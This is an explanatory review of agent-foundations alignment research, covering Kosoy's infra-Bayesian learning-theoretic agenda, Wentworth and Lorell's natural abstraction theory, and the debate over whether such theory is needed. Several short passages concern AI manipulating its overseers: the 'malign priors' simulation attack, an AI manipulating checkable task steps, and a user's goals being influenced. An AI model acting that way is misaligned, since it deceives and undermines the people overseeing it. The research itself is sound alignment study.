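Kosoy expects to succeed where MIRI failed partly because she thinks MIRI often had the wrong model of reasoning. Much of its research treated reasoning as a search for formal proofs, and the five-and-ten problem and the Löbian obstacle both arise for agents that reason this way. According to Kosoy, people and other general reasoners run experiments, in the world or in their heads, build models that explain the results, and use those models to decide what to do or think next. Even someone reading a mathematical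 proof relies on a learned model of the language it is written in.

She therefore starts from the mathematics of machine learning. She told the interviewer Will Petillo that she begins with AIXI and standard reinforcement learning theory, in which an agent learns by trial and reward, and then looks for what they leave out. She thinks the success of machine learning strongly supports the hypothesis that thinking consists mostly of learning.

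Several of the missing pieces correspond to MIRI's problems. Kosoy hopes that a theory of "metacognitive" agents, which learn about their own computations as well as the world, will explain logical uncertainty. Kosoy and Appel's infra-Bayesianism should help with decisions that involve other agents, because it does not need the usual realizability assumption. When two agents model each other, each is part of the other's environment, so that assumption tends to fail for at least one of them. Kosoy also expects infra-Bayesianism to provide a sound account of counterfactuals. A third line of work would explain how a learner can exploit the fact that large patterns in the world consist of smaller ones, and it might also explain why deep learning generalises as well as it does.

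Corrigibility is an exception. Kosoy is pessimistic about formalising it, and thinks having an AI learn human values and act on them is more promising. Her proposal for doing this is called Physicalist Superimitation. Her programme would therefore avoid MIRI's fifth problem instead of solving it.

Her other reason for optimism is that she thinks there is still time. She told Petillo that AI capable of threatening human survival was probably still "multiple decades" away. She did not follow MIRI into policy because, in her view, a successful policy only gives researchers more time, and the most important use of that time is work on theoretical foundations.

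Kosoy gave her reasons in her December 2023 review of Christiano's article. Christiano expects AI to improve gradually, with each advance coming into wide use before the next builds on it, while Yudkowsky expects sudden jumps. Kosoy thinks AI will need a new idea for each human ability it still lacks, so she expects a long wait but progress in spurts.

Self-improvement could produce the largest spurt. Christiano had modelled AI progress with the equation d*x*/d*t* = *x*², whose solution grows smoothly but becomes infinite at a finite date. Kosoy suggests combining two such curves, one for AI that speeds up research in ordinary ways and one for AI designed to improve itself, with progress following whichever is higher. With the equation written as d*x*/d*t* = *kx*², and a larger *k* for the second curve, the time left before *x* becomes infinite is 1/(*kx*). If *k* is ten times larger on the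 second curve, a wait of 50 years shrinks to 5 when that curve overtakes the first. This change can't be predicted from the rate of progress observed beforehand, so Kosoy's long timelines are less reassuring to a theorist than they first appear.

They are also hard to check. Kosoy declined to tell Petillo what AI would need to become more powerful, because she thinks it is better not to spread that information. AI has also improved a great deal since she wrote the review. Demski reports in *AFFINE a retrospective* that Claude 4.8, a 2026 model, passed "some sort of tipping point" for him, because he can now keep making progress with it.

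### Wentworth and Lorell: a shared bottleneck

Wentworth's plan is to understand agency and abstraction well enough to read the concepts inside a trained AI, find one that would make a good alignment target, and redirect the AI's planning towards it. *The Plan* (2025) presents this as typical of a family of plans. He and Lorell work mainly on natural abstraction because they think almost every plan not doomed for some other reason gets stuck on it. If they are right, progress on it would help even people who reject the rest of their plan.

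They also believe they can test their ideas without waiting for advanced AI. If the natural abstraction hypothesis is true, the best high-level concepts for describing a physical system depend mostly on the system rather than the observer. Their standard example is a box of gas. Each collision between molecules multiplies any uncertainty about their velocities, so an observer soon loses all useful information about the details. Only the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume of the box remain useful for prediction, whether the observer is a human, an alien or a superintelligence. A proposed theory of abstraction should yield those quantities for a gas, and the right ones for other ordinary systems.

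Wentworth argues that theory should come first because engineering by trial and error works well mainly in fields where theory has already narrowed the search. He expects to hand some of the research to AI if time is short. But people would still have to tell real progress from plausible rubbish, so he plans to keep building human understanding until very late.

One reader of *The Plan* replied that the pair were making little progress given how close to a solution they had said they were. The reader thought they had generalised from too few examples, and compared them to the Aristotelians whom Francis Bacon criticised for the same fault. The reader also doubted that concepts such as love and humour would be natural for an AI, since they may depend on how human minds work. The reader said they had not followed the research closely since the summer of 2024. But the objection about human concepts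 is serious, because a gas is an easy case in that its temperature does not depend on anyone's values.

### Altair and AFFINE: concepts first

Altair is more cautious. In *My research agenda in agent foundations*, he says he wants to do for agents what Newton did for moving bodies and the theory of computation did for algorithms. Like Yudkowsky, he thinks humanity may get only one chance to build a powerful AI safely, which he thinks makes theory unusually important. He uses proofs to find out how systems behave and doesn't aim for a provably safe AI.

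Altair began this work in 2022 and compared himself to a new doctoral student. He expected to have something worth writing up as a paper after three years and hoped for a substantial body of results after six, around the end of 2027, though he added that even these might be negative. A reader asked how anyone would know whether such research was making real progress. Altair answers in the agenda that a good definition should give sensible results on a list of test cases, such as a ball rolling downhill, biological evolution and a bottle cap that keeps water in. This is a weaker check than an experiment, but it can expose a bad definition quickly.

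AFFINE's organisers hope to make progress by dividing the work with AI. In *AFFINE a retrospective*, they argue that models are becoming very good at problems that can be stated precisely and whose answers can be checked reliably, as in programming and technical mathematics. Alignment's main problems have not yet been stated precisely, so they expect the scarce skill to be finding the right questions. They think funding and career incentives push newcomers away from this work. Halfway through the seminar, they paused it to tell participants that they were paying too much attention to presentable output.

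If this argument is right, a small group could matter because a few people with the right questions could direct a great deal of work done by AI. The argument would fail if AI also became better than people at choosing questions, or if people could not judge the answers.

### How separate are they from MIRI?

Kosoy has long been connected to MIRI. She discovered the subject through papers by Hutter and Jürgen Schmidhuber, then read Yudkowsky, posted her own ideas on LessWrong and went to workshops. MIRI eventually offered to pay her, and it supported her research before money from the Long-Term Future Fund allowed her to work full time. MIRI is still listed among CORAL's funders.

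Altair is a former MIRI fellow, and Demski, Garrabrant and Eisenstat were on its staff. AFFINE first raised money for people who had left MIRI, and its organisers are studying MIRI's old workshops as they plan new ones. Paul Rapoport co-wrote the new fifteen-author paper on infra-Bayesian agents and also worked with Demski on *Understanding Trust*.

Wentworth and Lorell have fewer formal ties, but they publish on the same forum and aim to resolve the same confusions. Conitzer's groups and the public funders are the most clearly independent, though Kosoy now sits on the senior editorial board of the Alignment Journal, whose advisers include Conitzer, Hutter and Christiano. Because of these connections, the continued work is weaker evidence that researchers independently agree the problems can be solved.

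### Who doubts that the theory is needed?

Most people in the field work on alignment without a theory of agents. According to Arb Research, iterative alignment assumes that language models don't seem very dangerous and might scale to AGI, that progress will be fairly smooth, and that the capabilities that matter are harder to achieve than alignment. Arb also lists the assumptions that models learn roughly human concepts and that training does not produce hidden planners with goals of their own. Arb's reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry, so few practitioners may hold all of these assumptions. But the assumptions matter a great deal. If models learn human concepts by default, for example, most of MIRI's ontology problem disappears.

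Christiano thinks there is already a plan, which is to align systems built with roughly today's methods. He is encouraged because researchers can experiment and because the effort could succeed in many different ways. One approach he favours breaks a task into small steps that people can check separately, so an AI has little opportunity to manipulate any one of them. Christiano also does theoretical research, but he doesn't think safety has to wait for a complete theory of minds.

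Kosoy objects in her review that few tasks divide up like this. Anyone can check a formal proof line by line, but an informal argument may use new concepts that a reader can learn only by reading much more of it. She thinks Christiano is repeating MIRI's mistake of treating proof as the model for reasoning.

She also doubts that safe imitation of humans can compete with other designs. A model that learns to predict human text has to reproduce spelling, style and errors as well as correct answers, which takes more resources than learning to do the task. Developers can improve the model by training it further with rewards, but it then no longer imitates a human, and the usual alignment problems return.

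Kosoy's broadest objection is that nobody knows why deep learning generalises as it does, so nobody knows when a safety method that works in tests will stop working. She borrows Yudkowsky's comparison to rocket design, where overlooking something important is much more likely to make the rocket explode than to make it use less fuel. She agrees with Christiano that experiments are valuable, but thinks they are far more useful with a theory to interpret them. This is a good argument for wanting a theory of learning, but a weaker one for wanting a theory of agents in particular. AISI funds some projects to develop a theory of learning without a theory of agents.

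Some theorists have doubts of their own. Conitzer, in *Conceptual Research on AI Safety*, asks whether researchers move too easily between abstract superintelligence and today's language models, and whether "agent" is a good concept for thinking about either. Altair accepts the concept but thinks one more person would usually do more good by helping to slow AI down than by working on agent foundations. He makes an exception for himself because he is best at theory.

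## What has the learning-theoretic agenda proved?

Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda aims to develop a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents. Kosoy (2023), in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, compared its purpose to that of cryptography, where a proof shows that a protocol is secure if certain assumptions hold, so people can concentrate on checking those assumptions. So far the agenda has produced theorems about simplified learning problems, a first set of experiments, and an alignment proposal that is still informal.

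### Regret as a measure of learning

Kosoy takes a property that a capable agent should have and restates it as a limit on regret. Regret is how much worse a learner does than if it had known the environment and followed the best policy for it. She then tries to prove which agents can stay within the limit, for which sets of hypotheses, and how much data and computation they need.

Suppose one slot machine pays $1 on 70% of plays and another on 30%. A player who knew this would average 70 cents a play, while one who picks a machine at random each time would average 50 cents, so the random player's regret after *T* plays is 0.2*T* dollars. For a player who learns, regret grows more slowly than *T*, so the average regret per play falls towards zero. If regret grows like √*T*, for example, it is around $100 after 10,000 plays, or 1 cent a play, and around $1,000 after a million plays, or a tenth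 of a cent a play.

A regret bound has to hold for every hypothesis the learner considers. AIXI is optimal only on average over its prior. Kosoy objects that we observe just one universe, so good average performance across many gives little assurance about performance in ours.

### When the truth is outside the hypotheses

Most regret bounds assume realizability, meaning that the true environment is among the learner's hypotheses. A learner that considers only two biases for a fair coin swings between them forever, and adding more hypotheses does not always help. Gelb (2025), in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, describes a learner that initially considers every possible bias equally likely. The coin then lands heads once, tails twice, heads four times, tails eight times, and so on. The learner's probability of heads swings between roughly one third and two thirds.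 At the end of each run, the learner favours the side that just came up, but the next run, twice as long, contains only the other side.

Gelb's other example adds an opponent, Omega, who asks Bob one of two yes-or-no questions. Bob is a Bayesian and gives each answer an even chance. A correct bet wins him $1.10 and a wrong one loses him $1, so he expects to gain 5 cents per bet on average. But Omega can predict both the answers and Bob's bets, and picks a question Bob will get wrong whenever there is one. Bob therefore wins only when he would be right on both questions, which happens a quarter of the time, and he loses an average of 47.5 cents a round.

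Infra-Bayesianism replaces Bob's single probability distribution with a credal set, a set of distributions used when the agent cannot say which is right. The agent finds each action's lowest expected payoff across the set and takes the action for which it is highest. The credal set of Ingrid, Gelb's infra-Bayesian character, includes distributions in which Omega's choice of question depends on the answers. Whichever way she bets, she would lose under at least one of these distributions, so she declines and keeps her money.

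A coin shows how the rule works. Suppose its chance of heads lies somewhere between 0.4 and 0.7, and a correct bet pays $1.

| Bet | Expected payoff if the chance of heads is 0.4 | Expected payoff if it is 0.7 | Guaranteed expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | $0.40 | $0.70 | $0.40 |
| Tails | $0.60 | $0.30 | $0.30 |
| Side chosen by a hidden fair coin flip | $0.50 | $0.50 | $0.50 |

The agent therefore flips a coin of its own. A Bayesian who considered every value in the range equally likely would put the chance of heads at 0.55 and bet on heads, expecting 55 cents but possibly earning only 40. The agent's flip has to stay hidden, because an opponent who saw it before setting the bias of the coin being bet on could make the chance of heads 0.4 when the agent bets on heads and 0.7 when it bets on tails. The guarantee would then drop to 35 cents on average.

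The agent has to learn when it has several such hypotheses and does not know which is true. Each hypothesis assigns a credal set to every action. In every round, nature may pick any distribution that the true hypothesis allows, and its choice may depend on everything the agent has done so far. If *V* is the best reward per round that the true hypothesis guarantees, regret after *T* rounds is *TV* minus the agent's expected total reward.

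This benchmark is modest. For the coin, it is $500 after 1,000 rounds, even if heads came up 700 times and always betting on heads would have earned $700. Appel and Kosoy (2025) chose it in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* because, in some environments, regret against the stricter benchmark of the best choice in hindsight must grow exponentially with the length of the task.

The benchmark rises if a more informative hypothesis is also true. If the agent also considers the hypothesis that the chance of heads is between 0.6 and 0.7, and that hypothesis is correct, low regret requires earning about 60 cents a round. The worst-case rule applies within each hypothesis, so the agent can still learn that it can earn more than its broadest hypothesis guarantees.

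Infra-Bayesianism therefore weakens realizability. One of the agent's hypotheses must still be true, but it no longer has to be complete. *Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025) gives the example of a hypothesis that can use physics to limit where a car may be a moment from now and leave open what the driver will do.

### Updating without changing plans

An agent that follows the worst-case rule might abandon a plan that had looked best at the start if it simply applied Bayes's rule to each distribution in its credal set. This can happen because its worst case depends on payoffs in all possible futures, including those an observation has just ruled out.

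Infra-Bayesianism solves this by attaching two numbers to each distribution, a scale and an offset. Suppose that under one distribution a light turns red with probability 0.25, and the agent then earns $2. If the light turns green, the distribution gets a scale of 0.75 and an offset of $0.50, which is 0.25 times $2. A plan that would then earn *x* dollars is worth 0.75*x* + 0.50, the same as before the light changed. The agent therefore compares its worst cases as it did before and has no reason to change its plan. According to Kosoy, this rule is equivalent to one that the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler had already described in different mathematical terms.

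### Predictors

The theory handles Newcomb's problem by letting an imaginary adversary choose the prediction and counting a wrong prediction as the best possible outcome for the agent. The adversary wants the agent to do badly, so it always predicts correctly. Suppose the closed box may hold $10 and the open one holds $1. Taking only the closed box guarantees $10 and taking both guarantees $1, so an agent following the worst-case rule takes only the closed box.

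This works only if the agent's behaviour can expose a wrong prediction. In a version with transparent boxes, the predictor fills the large box only if it expects the agent to leave the small box after seeing the large one full. The adversary can wrongly predict that the agent would take both, and leave the large box empty. Nothing the agent does will then reveal the error, because the prediction was about what it would do if the large box were full. Adding a little noise, so that the large box is occasionally full whatever the prediction, makes the error detectable again.

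This requirement is called pseudocausality. *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, the introductory series that includes Gelb's article, states a theorem that relates the best policy in the infra-Bayesian model to the best policy in the original problem when pseudocausality holds. The series treats these puzzles as situations that an agent meets repeatedly and can learn about.

### Which hypotheses can an agent learn?

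Appel and Kosoy call a class of hypotheses learnable if some algorithm keeps regret below a constant times *T*<sup>*p*</sup>, for some *p* less than 1. To find out which classes are learnable, they adapted the decision-estimation coefficient, which Dylan Foster and colleagues devised for ordinary learning problems. It measures how much reward an agent must risk losing under hypotheses it cannot yet tell apart from its current beliefs.

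The class is learnable if the agent can form accurate beliefs and this coefficient shrinks fast enough as the error in those beliefs falls. If the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every power of the error, no algorithm can learn the class. The exact rate at which regret grows is less certain. For example, when the coefficient shrinks like the square root of the error, Appel and Kosoy's upper bound on regret grows like *T*<sup>3/4</sup> and their lower bound like *T*<sup>1/2</sup>.

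Their algorithm gets its beliefs from a prediction market, as logical induction does. Each hypothesis has a bettor, who bets against the market when its odds fall outside the hypothesis's credal set. The algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. If the odds kept contradicting a true hypothesis, its bettor would eventually own more than all the money in the market, which is impossible. With 1,000 hypotheses and a maximum possible error of 1 per round, there is a 99% probability that the market's errors add up to at most about 12, however many rounds there are.

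The market also needs a pessimist, a trader that bets rewards will be lower than the market predicts. Suppose a true hypothesis guarantees a reward of at least 0.7 for an action that actually yields 0.8. A market that keeps predicting 0.9 never contradicts the hypothesis, but it overestimates the reward. The pessimist profits from this error until the market corrects it.

Appel and Kosoy's market resembles logical induction mainly in technique. Unlike logical induction, it guides an agent's actions and has explicit rates, but it does not deal with uncertainty about mathematics.

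They applied the theory to two kinds of problem. In robust linear bandits, an agent repeatedly chooses an action, and equations that are linear in the unknown parameters determine its credal set. Kosoy had already proved that regret can grow like √*T* here. The new bound keeps that rate but grows in proportion to the dimension of the hypothesis class, whereas the old one grew with the square of the dimension.

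In the other problem, the agent moves among *S* states using *A* actions, in episodes of length *H*, and nature chooses each move's result from a credal set. Apart from logarithmic factors, regret over *T* episodes grows no faster than *H*√(*S*³*AT*). The best earlier bound grew like *T*<sup>2/3</sup>, so the new one is eventually lower. With ten states, four actions and rewards on the same scale, this happens only after about 40 million episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms.

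Both results assume that the class contains a true hypothesis. In the second problem, the agent also starts over in every episode, so no mistake is permanent. Appel and Kosoy did not try to make their algorithms computationally efficient.

### Efficient learning and its limits

Most recently, in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, Kosoy and Pathak (2026) found a version of the linear problem that is solvable in polynomial time with regret of about √*T*. No algorithm can improve on that rate by more than logarithmic factors. Vinayak Pathak lists CORAL as an affiliation, so the group is no longer just Kosoy and Appel.

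In this version, the actions and the outcomes each form a ball in some number of dimensions. Each hypothesis is a set of linear equations that determine which average outcomes an action can have. The learner doesn't know the equations, so it uses an ellipsoid (a stretched ball) to record which combinations of action and outcome the evidence supports. It chooses the action that looks best by this record and repeats it. The ellipsoid starts small and leaves out many bad outcomes, so actions tend to look better than they are. When the results fall too far outside the ellipsoid, the learner enlarges it and chooses again, which happens only about log *T* times.

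The first version of the algorithm played each action for a fixed number of rounds before checking the results, and its regret over *T* rounds grew like *T*<sup>2/3</sup>. Checking after every round reduces this to √*T*, apart from logarithmic factors. For a million rounds, *T*<sup>2/3</sup> is 10,000 and √*T* is 1,000. Kosoy and Pathak credit this improvement to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, working from their notes.

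They also proved that small changes make the problem NP-hard, meaning that an efficient solution would also solve a large family of problems that nobody knows how to solve efficiently. One such change replaces the ball of outcomes with a simplex, the shape formed by all the probability distributions over a finite list. This is a serious limitation, because many ordinary problems have a finite list of outcomes. Slightly more complicated equations, or a set of actions with many flat sides, also make the problem hard.

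In all these cases, finding the best action is hard even when the true hypothesis is known. Kosoy and Pathak also constructed a case in which finding the best action is easy once the hypothesis is known, but learning is still hard. These worst-case results do not rule out methods that usually work. But an efficient algorithm with a guarantee will need hypotheses with some special structure, and nobody yet knows what that structure should be.

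### Predicting more than one possibility

*Ambiguous Online Learning* deals only with prediction. For each case, a hypothesis gives a set of possible labels without assigning them probabilities, and the learner also predicts a set. For instance, if a Python file begins with "2=", the next character must be another "=", but after "2==" many characters are possible. A prediction is overconfident if it leaves out the label that appears, and underconfident if it includes a label that the true hypothesis excludes.

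Kosoy proved that every class of hypotheses falls into one of three groups, based on how many mistakes the best learner makes in the worst case over *N* rounds. The number of mistakes stays below a constant, grows like √*N* (apart from logarithmic factors), or grows in proportion to *N*. In the standard theory, where each case has one correct label, only the first and last can occur.

An adaptation of one of Kosoy's examples shows how ambiguity leads to more mistakes. Suppose there are 100 lamps. One always shines green, and the others can shine red or green, but the learner does not know which lamp is the fixed one. When it predicts "green only" for a lamp, an adversary can make that lamp shine red, so the learner makes a mistake and rules out only one lamp. If it keeps predicting "red or green" for some lamp, the adversary can keep that lamp green and make it the fixed one, so all those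 predictions were underconfident. In 10,000 rounds, the adversary can force 99 mistakes, whereas in the standard theory a learner with 100 hypotheses never needs to make more than six.

The theorem assumes that the number of labels is finite and that the class contains a true hypothesis. It gives the agenda a precise account of how hard it is to learn from incomplete descriptions, but it doesn't cover how to act on the predictions.

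### The 2026 experiments

Aryal and colleagues built what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent. It handles only small problems in which its actions do not change the state of the world. When they gave it ordinary probabilities and no credal sets, it behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent on four two-armed bandits (choices between two slot machines), as the theory predicts.

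Aryal and colleagues then let the payout rates vary from round to round, between 0.3 and 0.7 for one arm and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the other. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulled the second arm, whose payout rate was never below 0.4. The Bayesian agents it outperformed started out certain of one extreme combination of rates. The researchers acknowledge that a Bayesian agent would also pull the second arm if it considered all the allowed combinations equally likely.

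In their version of Newcomb's problem, the closed box holds $10 or nothing and the open box holds $1. Taking only the closed box pays more on average if the predictor's accuracy is above 55%, and the agent switched strategy at that point. It started with the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it didn't need to learn anything. An evidential decision theorist would also take one box when the predictor is reliable, so this test does not distinguish the two theories.

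In the most informative experiment, agents chose between two arms, one of which gave a reward 70% of the time and the other 30%. Some worlds were safe, but in risky ones the 70% arm was a trap that sometimes carried a penalty of 1,000. The Bayesian agents started with a probability that the world was risky, while the infra-Bayesian agent prepared for both kinds of world. The table shows the results for agents that always chose the arm they currently rated higher.

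| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 99% | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |

The infra-Bayesian agent avoided disaster without needing an estimate of the risk. It did no better than a Bayesian with the right estimate, and in mostly safe worlds its median regret was about 100 times higher. An agent that chooses the worse arm 99 times has a regret of 39.6. The agent could learn which arm gave more reward, but that was also the arm that might be trapped.

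Aryal and colleagues note that the agent's regret still grows in proportion to time. They measured it against a player who knows everything about the world, a stricter standard than the one in Appel and Kosoy's theorems. The experiments show that a program can carry out the theory's calculations and that these calculations produce the expected caution. They don't test whether the methods work on the problems the theory is meant for, which are too complicated to describe in full.

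### Traps and passwords

Irreversible mistakes are a problem for any theory based on regret. Suppose action A leads to permanent success and action B to permanent failure in one environment, and the opposite is true in another. An agent that has to choose without knowing which environment it is in cannot have low regret in both. The regret theorems rely on assumptions that exclude such traps, but the real world has many of them. Calculating the plan that is best on average is also NP-hard when there are traps, even with a small number of simple hypotheses.

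Kosoy's main idea for dealing with traps is the metacognitive agent, which learns about computations as well as the world. Running most programs does no lasting harm, so the agent can experiment with computations and use what it learns to plan its actions. In a later review of the agenda, Kosoy wrote that the idea seemed increasingly important but still lacked in-depth analysis. In another approach, the agent starts with actions known to be safe and uses what it learns from them to find other safe actions.

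Even a simple environment without traps can take a very long time to learn. If a terminal rewards the agent only for entering a secret 20-bit password, the agent has about a million passwords to try, even though a very short program can simulate the terminal. Kosoy suggests treating the password as random noise, so that a regret bound does not require the agent to discover it.

### Building large models from small parts

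A realistic model of the world is too large for the standard algorithms, which need more resources as the number of states grows. Twenty objects with ten possible states each can be in 10<sup>20</sup> combined states. People cope because the world has structure. Its parts are often nearly independent, and its processes take place on different scales of space and time.

Kosoy wants a language that describes this structure briefly and still lets an agent plan and learn efficiently. The language behind AIXI includes every computer program, and some programs run for a very long time or never stop. One alternative combines models in only two ways, by placing independent parts side by side or by nesting fast processes inside slow ones. An agent can then find the best policy in time polynomial in the description's length. Kosoy has not yet proved regret bounds for learning such models.

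String machines are a more general candidate. They use diagrams of boxes joined by wires to build automata, which are simple machines that move between states as they read symbols. A short diagram can describe an automaton with an enormous number of states. In the original version, the output could grow exponentially with the input, and there was no natural way to limit running time. Çataltepe and Kosoy (2024), in *Time complexity for deterministic string machines*, added a measure of size to the mathematical objects that pass through the diagrams. They proved that the machines run in polynomial time under certain conditions, with basic results for machines that have finitely many states and involve no chance.

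These results concern running string machines, but the agenda also needs an algorithm that can learn an unknown machine from data. The resources it uses must depend on the size of the diagram, not on the number of states. Kosoy wrote in the later review that the search for a suitable language was "still very much open", and *Ambiguous Online Learning* came out of that search.

Kosoy finds it plausible that transformers, the networks behind current language models, learn in roughly the way the agenda is looking for. If so, a theory of deep learning could reveal the right language. She gives this work lower priority because many academics already do it and a breakthrough might speed up AI capabilities. That leaves a large gap, since none of the agenda's theorems describes how a trained neural network will behave.

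### Infra-Bayesian physicalism

AIXI's hypotheses describe the data that reaches the agent, so an agent like AIXI privileges its own viewpoint when it judges which explanation is simplest. Physics describes particles and fields, whereas a theory of the coloured points on one person's retina would be extremely complicated.

An agent could be easy to manipulate if it finds it simpler to believe that someone is simulating its experiences than that it occupies one particular place in a vast universe. The simulator it imagines could then influence what it does. Christiano described an attack of this kind, and thinking about it led Kosoy to the problem. She discusses such "malign priors" in an interview, Filan (2022), *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*.

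Her solution, described in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, is to give the agent hypotheses about the whole universe. Each hypothesis covers the possible states of the universe and the outputs of computer programs, and a mathematical operation called the bridge transform derives which programs the universe is running. The agent is one of those programs, so it needs no separate rule for finding itself in the world. Its goals can refer to any program.

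The original theory implied the monotonicity principle, under which an agent could want a program to run but could never prefer that it not run. For example, the agent could not object to a computation that amounted to someone suffering. Kosoy called this conflict with human preferences the strongest objection to the theory. She has since proposed a version without the principle and wrote that this could be very important.

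### Physicalist Superimitation

Physicalist Superimitation is Kosoy's proposal for aligning an AI with these tools. Systems that imitate people usually aim to do a task as well as the person they copy. A superimitator would work out what the person is trying to achieve and pursue the same goal more effectively. For each hypothesis about the universe, the AI would go through these steps:

1. Find all the agents among the programs that the universe runs.
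2. Identify which of them is the user, and discard the hypothesis if there is no user or more than one.
3. Infer the user's utility function.

It would then choose the policy with the highest expected utility, using each hypothesis's own user to judge the results under that hypothesis.

Kosoy proposes finding agents by measuring how well a program pursues some goal, with a penalty for goals that take a long time to describe. Without the penalty, a rock would count as a perfect agent whose goal is to do exactly what a rock does. The AI could start in a room with one person who reads its output while it watches them through a camera, and identify the user as the agent that interacts with it most closely at the beginning. It would infer the user's goals only from the time before it began to influence the user, so it would gain nothing by changing them.

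The proposal depends on several conjectures, including one that an ideal agent's behaviour determines its utility function, apart from unimportant differences. Kosoy later noted that this was false as stated, though other versions may be true. Even a correct version would cover only agents that already pursue their goals perfectly, which leaves the AI nothing to improve. With imperfect agents such as humans, the AI's mistakes about the goal could cancel out the benefit of pursuing it better. Kosoy suggests giving the AI more computing power than the user, but has not shown that this would be enough.

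A further conjecture is that two physicalist agents with similar priors and mostly the same evidence will reach similar beliefs. If so, the AI should not adopt a dangerous hypothesis that its user would reject. But this requires the user to be a physicalist agent too, and Kosoy is unsure whether humans are.

Physicalist Superimitation is therefore an outline of what a solution might look like. Kosoy plans to solve the agenda's basic problems first, then study the proposal in unrealistic models and gradually make them more realistic. She considers the case for a theory of agents much stronger than the case for this use of it, and expects the theory to also help with other alignment methods.

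### Objections and replies

The worst-case rule is open to question. In the trap experiment, the agent gave up a lot by following it when the danger was rare, and an agent whose hypotheses leave too much open will pass up many good opportunities. Kosoy and Pathak point to a theorem in economics that derives the rule from natural assumptions about preferences. Kosoy has conjectured a similar result for infra-Bayesianism, and she thinks proving it would largely settle whether the rule is correct. The agent's designers would still have to give it hypotheses narrow enough to be useful.

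In the comments on Gelb's article, a reader questioned the argument that an agent cannot learn about a world more complicated than itself. Suppose the agent must decide whether an unknown function gives the size of the largest group of points in a network that are all connected to one another, or of the largest group with no connections between them. Both are very hard to compute in general, but the agent can ask about a network where every point is connected to every other, and the answer identifies the function. Another commenter replied that such cases are contrived. No practical set of hypotheses is likely to be learnable and also include an exact description of the universe. Still, the reader's example shows that the complexity of individual hypotheses cannot by itself determine how hard a set of them is to learn.

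Others object that people have no consistent utility function for an AI to infer. Kosoy answers that people correct many of their inconsistencies once they recognise them as mistakes, which suggests that the inconsistencies come from noise or limited thinking time more than from a lack of goals. She also argues that calling an AI "aligned" assumes that people have reasonably definite values. She would start with the simplest model of a person and extend it if it proved inadequate. That is a reasonable way to do research, but it leaves a major assumption of Physicalist Superimitation untested.

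The work is also hard to read, which makes it hard to check. *Result of the bounty contest to explain infra-Bayes* reports on a $1,480 prize for an explanation in game-theoretic terms. No entry did exactly what the organiser asked, and David Matolcsi received 75% of the money for a non-technical introduction. Gelb's series has since made the basic ideas easier to follow, and readers can follow the recent papers without knowing the earlier ones.

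## What has the natural-abstraction research established?

Wentworth and Lorell's research on natural abstraction starts from the example of a box of gas, in which chaos quickly leaves only the total energy, the volume and the number of molecules useful for prediction. If every collision made errors ten times larger, an observer who initially knew each molecule's velocity to one part in 10<sup>30</sup> would know almost nothing about it after 30 collisions, and a molecule of ordinary air has billions of collisions a second. Collisions don't change the total energy, the volume or the number of molecules, and the best remaining prediction is a standard formula for the spread of molecular speeds, which depends only on those three numbers.

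Soares, whom Wentworth quotes in *The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023), pointed out that to do better, even a superintelligence would need almost perfect knowledge of the starting conditions and enough computing power to simulate every collision.

The natural abstraction hypothesis extends this idea from gases to the rest of the world. LessWrong's *Natural Abstraction* divides it into two claims. The first is that the information relevant far away from a system is usually much simpler than the system itself, and that people's everyday concepts are summaries of such information. The second is that a wide variety of minds will learn to use roughly the same summaries. Wentworth and Lorell have proved theorems about when two minds must share a concept, but the evidence is mixed on whether real minds meet the theorems' conditions.

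### The Telephone Theorem

*The Telephone Theorem* compares how information spreads through the world to the game of Telephone, in which players whisper a message down a line and errors accumulate. It considers a source surrounded by layers, where information about the source can reach layer *n* + 1 only through layer *n*. Each layer therefore contains at most as much information about the source as the one before.

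The amount of information that each layer carries about the source never rises as we move outwards and cannot fall below zero, so it must settle at some level. Once it has settled, moving outwards loses no information, so neighbouring layers must support the same conclusions about the source. An observer must therefore be able to calculate the same quantity from either layer. According to the theorem, these conserved quantities carry all the information that survives over long distances. For the gas, the layers are successive moments and the conserved quantity is the energy.

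Suppose the message is a single yes or no, and each player passes on the opposite of what they heard 10% of the time. After ten players the answer is right 55.4% of the time, and after thirty it is right 50.06% of the time, which is hardly better than guessing.

The mathematics behind this is simple. It describes what happens in the limit, but not how far away the limit is. It also doesn't show that the surviving information is simple. A system might conserve millions of numbers, and the far-away summary would then be nearly as complicated as the system.

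### Natural latents

A latent variable, such as the bias of a coin, is used in a model to explain observations but is not directly observed itself. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) call a latent variable natural if it meets two conditions. Let *X*<sub>1</sub> and *X*<sub>2</sub> be two parts of a system, and let Λ be the latent variable.

- **Mediation:** Λ accounts for everything the two parts have in common. Someone who knows Λ learns nothing more about *X*<sub>2</sub> by looking at *X*<sub>1</sub>. In symbols, P(*X*<sub>1</sub>, *X*<sub>2</sub> | Λ) = P(*X*<sub>1</sub> | Λ) × P(*X*<sub>2</sub> | Λ).
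- **Redundancy:** Either part is enough to work out Λ. In symbols, H(Λ | *X*<sub>1</sub>) = 0 and H(Λ | *X*<sub>2</sub>) = 0. Here H is entropy, the uncertainty that remains, measured in bits. A fair coin flip has an entropy of one bit.

Few real variables meet both conditions exactly, so the theory allows small errors. The mediation error, ε<sub>med</sub>, is the number of bits that the two parts still share once Λ is known. The redundancy error, ε<sub>red</sub>, is the uncertainty about Λ that remains after seeing only one part.

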